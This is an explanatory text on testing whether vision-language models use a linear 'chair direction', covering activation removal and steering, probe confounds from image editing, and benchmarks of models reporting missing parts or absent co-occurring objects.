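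### Adding and removing the chair direction

To find out whether the network uses the direction, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change. The questions are "Is there a chair?" and "Is there a table?", and a clean intervention should give these results:

| Photograph | Change | Chair answer | Table answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and table | Remove the chair direction | Yes becomes no | Stays yes |
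| Table only | Remove the chair direction | Stays no | Stays yes |
| Neither | Add the chair direction | No becomes yes | Stays no |

Removal uses the filter $w$ to measure the chair and the pattern $a$ to subtract it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot a}\,a.$$

In the three-axis example, this turns the activations for a chair and a table into exactly those for a table alone. Using the pattern for both purposes would also remove part of the table, leaving the table axis at 0.72 instead of 1.

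Any large change can disrupt a network, so the researcher should repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length, and also ask about something unrelated, such as a giraffe. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used a similar control when testing what a VLM reads from diagrams. It replaced selected activations with an average, then subtracted the effect of the same replacement in a control condition.

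If no answer changes, the direction may matter at another layer. For one model in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe succeeded at every layer, but changing the activations had its largest effect at layer 5. If the giraffe answer also becomes "yes", the vector is pushing the model toward "yes" in general. The researcher should then reduce the vector's strength or rebuild it from activations recorded before the question. If the table answer changes, the vector probably contains a table component.

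The test result also depends on the choice of photographs. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) removed the directions for single objects from the image representations of two vision-language models. Removal worked much better on objects the models had hallucinated than on objects in the picture. A test that removes only hallucinated objects would therefore make the method look more effective than it is.

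#### When the intervention also moves the table

If the chair vector contains a table component, adding it may make the model report a chair partly because tables usually appear with chairs. To test this, the researcher can split the vector into a part along the table direction and a remainder, then add each separately. If the table part alone makes the model report a chair, some of the full vector's effect came from the association.

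Even a clean chair vector can change the table answer, because later layers may associate the added chair with a table just as they would a real one. The researcher can measure the table score immediately after the intervention and again in later layers. An immediate rise means the vector contains some of the table concept. If the score rises only in later layers, the network's own associations caused it, and cleaning the vector further won't prevent it. A fair limit on the change in the table answer is the change caused by adding a real chair to the scene.

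### Photographs with an essential part missing

*MissingBench-Verified*, which appeared in July 2026 and was later revised, applies several of these ideas to parts of objects. The researchers edited 175 photographs of ordinary objects to make 452 copies, each missing one part that the object needs to work, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. For both the originals and the copies, they asked nine VLMs whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

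After the models answered, the researchers showed them a simulated detector report that correctly listed the part as missing and asked them to reconsider. The last column shows the result.

| Model | Correct on originals | Noticed the missing part | Noticed after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
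| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| People | 100% | 97.6% | |

The high scores on the originals could be misleading, because a model that always answered "visible" would score 100% there. All nine models missed the same 73 absences. The wording of the question probably didn't cause these errors, because five of the models ranked in the same order when the researchers asked them to list every part they could see, using a prompt that didn't name the missing part.

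The human figure slightly overstates human performance because the researchers redid an edit if at least two of the three people failed to notice the absence. However, they sent back only 21 of the 452 items for any reason, and the gap between people and models is far too large for this to explain.

These errors look like the earlier case of the hidden chair leg, except that here the part is missing. The rest of the bicycle may evoke a handlebar strongly enough for the model to report one. The answers alone can't confirm this, since a model could also answer "visible" by default without representing a handlebar.

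#### What the probe may be detecting

The researchers trained a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B to separate edited photographs from originals, keeping all versions of each photograph in either the training set or the test set. The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94 from the second layer on. The model's immediate answer, without reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.82 on the same task. After reasoning, the model detected only 29% of the absences.

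One explanation is that the model registers the absence but loses that information before it answers. The other is that the probe detects signs of editing. The researchers used a generative editor for 64% of the items and a manual eraser for the rest, and most edited copies have a different resolution from their originals. Every edited photograph is also missing a part, so the labels can't distinguish the absence from the editing.

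A control in the same work favours the second explanation. A probe had an AUROC of 0.727 when it used only image tokens from the area of the missing part, and 0.734 when it used tokens from an area far from it. This result is not conclusive, because the vision encoder can copy information about a missing handlebar to other patches.

Research on detecting edited images shows that such traces can be strong. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied editors that compress and rebuild the whole picture even when they change only a small area. One detector classified real photographs as fake 91% of the time after they had only been compressed and rebuilt. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 55%. Nguyen and colleagues found that their trained detectors also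 responded to an editor's output after the edit had been undone. That editor was an earlier version of the one used for most of the MissingBench edits.

However, a linear probe may miss some of the traces that a specialised detector finds. *Déjà VAE* (2026) cites work in which linear probes on vision models detected generated images but were "essentially blind" to real photographs that had only gone through an autoencoder. The MissingBench probe could still be detecting traces of editing, because its images also differ in resolution and in how the editor redrew them.

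Four kinds of control photograph would help decide between the explanations:

| Control photograph | Editing trace | Part missing | Score if the probe detects absence | Score if it detects editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original that has gone through the editor unchanged | Yes | No | Low | High |
| Photograph from which the editor removed an irrelevant sticker | Yes | No | Low | High |
| Original with only the edited patch pasted in | In the patch | Yes | High | Lower |
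| Bicycle photographed after someone took off the handlebar | No | Yes | High | Low |

The unchanged original and the real bicycle without a handlebar would be the most useful pair, because each has one property without the other. Because pasting in a patch creates a seam, the pasted-patch control needs a matching image in which the researcher pastes in an original patch with the same outline. An easier first step would be to train the probe on the manual eraser's edits and test it on the generative editor's. Poor transfer would suggest that the probe relies on traces of one tool.

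#### What steering changed

The researchers also subtracted the average activation for original photographs from the average for edited ones, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations at layer 27. They tested this on 179 new pairs. The last column below gives $d'$, the sensitivity measure from the imagery experiments, calculated from their figures.

| Strength | Noticed the missing part | Called a present part missing | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ |
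|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9% | 2.8% | 62.6% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 45.8% | 7.8% | 69.0% | 1.31 |
| 8 | 65.2% | 21.8% | 71.7% | 1.17 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on edited and original photographs, rose by nine points, but $d'$ did not improve. The model became more willing to answer "not visible" for edited and original photographs alike, which raised balanced accuracy because it had rarely given that answer before. Asking the model to act as a careful inspector and think step by step had much the same effect. It correctly reported 45.6% of absences, with 7.5% false reports.

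The steering result shows that the direction affects the answer, which the probe could not show. It does not show that the model made better use of information about the missing part. Adding the probe's own direction at the same layer barely changed the reasoned answers, although that direction separated new pairs with an AUROC of 0.90.

### Deleting objects that usually appear together

Other benchmarks delete whole objects that the rest of the scene makes likely. In one example, *AutoHallusion* (2024) removed the bar stools from a picture of a modern kitchen, and a VLM still described two at the counter. *BEAF* (2024) compares a model's answers before and after a deletion to test whether the answers change to match the picture.

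For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) started with pictures of two things that often occur together, erased one, and asked models about the missing one in several ways. With ordinary prompts, accuracy on 1,595 such pictures ranged from 29.3% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B to 64.5% for Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for most of the models tested with both kinds of prompt.

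Part of the difficulty comes from how the questions are worded. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 57.8% on direct questions but 31.6% on questions that offered a choice between two absent things, such as wheels or chicken wings under a skateboard. The pictures also mix features that are merely associated with an object and features that are part of it, as wheels are part of a skateboard. A test of a chair direction should use the direct questions and analyse missing parts of the chair separately from missing objects that usually appear with it.

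A researcher can measure how much a visible object contributes to a false report by replacing that object. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced an object with one that seldom appears in that kind of scene, then asked about absent things that usually accompany the original object. If a table causes false reports of a chair, replacing the table with a surfboard should make those reports less likely.

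| Model | Correct about absent companions, original picture | After replacing the object |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72.4% | 79.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 94.8% | 95.0% |

For Kimi-VL, the replaced object seems to account for about two fifths of the errors, while for LLaVA-NEXT it accounts for very few. The remaining errors could come from the rest of the scene or from the question. The models also became 2.8 to 5.4 points less accurate about objects that were still in the picture. Xu and colleagues attribute this to lost context, but acknowledge that the image generator may have damaged some of those objects.

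Deleting an object from a picture can also leave evidence of it behind. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excluded pictures in which, for example, the red glare of an erased car's tail lights was still visible. A model that infers a chair from its shadow on the floor is using evidence in the picture, so that inference should not count as an evoked chair.

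Using photographs that never contained the object avoids the need for editing. *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) collected captions for 664 pictures without people. An editor had removed the only person from 102 of them, and the rest had never contained one. Captions from 22 open VLMs mentioned a person 48.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for captions written by people. The models exceeded the human rate on both kinds of picture, so traces of editing can't explain the result.

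The models' captions mentioned people far more often when the scene contained tableware, tools or devices than when it contained animals or plants. This looks like an association with things people use, but the instructions asked for a best guess about what was happening, so a caption about someone preparing dinner may be an inference rather than a report that a person is visible. A chair score for such pictures would need the same caution, so the researcher should ask directly whether the object is visible.

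### Checking a claim to have found "the chair direction"

These questions help to judge a published claim that a direction represents chairs:

1. Do the researchers name the model, the layer and the position, and say what they count as a chair?
2. Did the comparison photographs include tables, stools and dining rooms without chairs?
3. Do chairs in unusual places score higher than dining rooms without chairs?
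4. Does the direction work for types of chair, settings and image sources that the researchers left out when building it?
5. How well do a table direction and directions from shuffled labels do on the same photographs?
6. If the researchers edited the photographs, did they also test unchanged photographs that had gone through the same editor?
7. Does removing the direction change answers about visible chairs and leave answers about tables and unrelated objects alone?
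8. After steering, did the model distinguish the two kinds of photograph better, or did it only give one answer more often?
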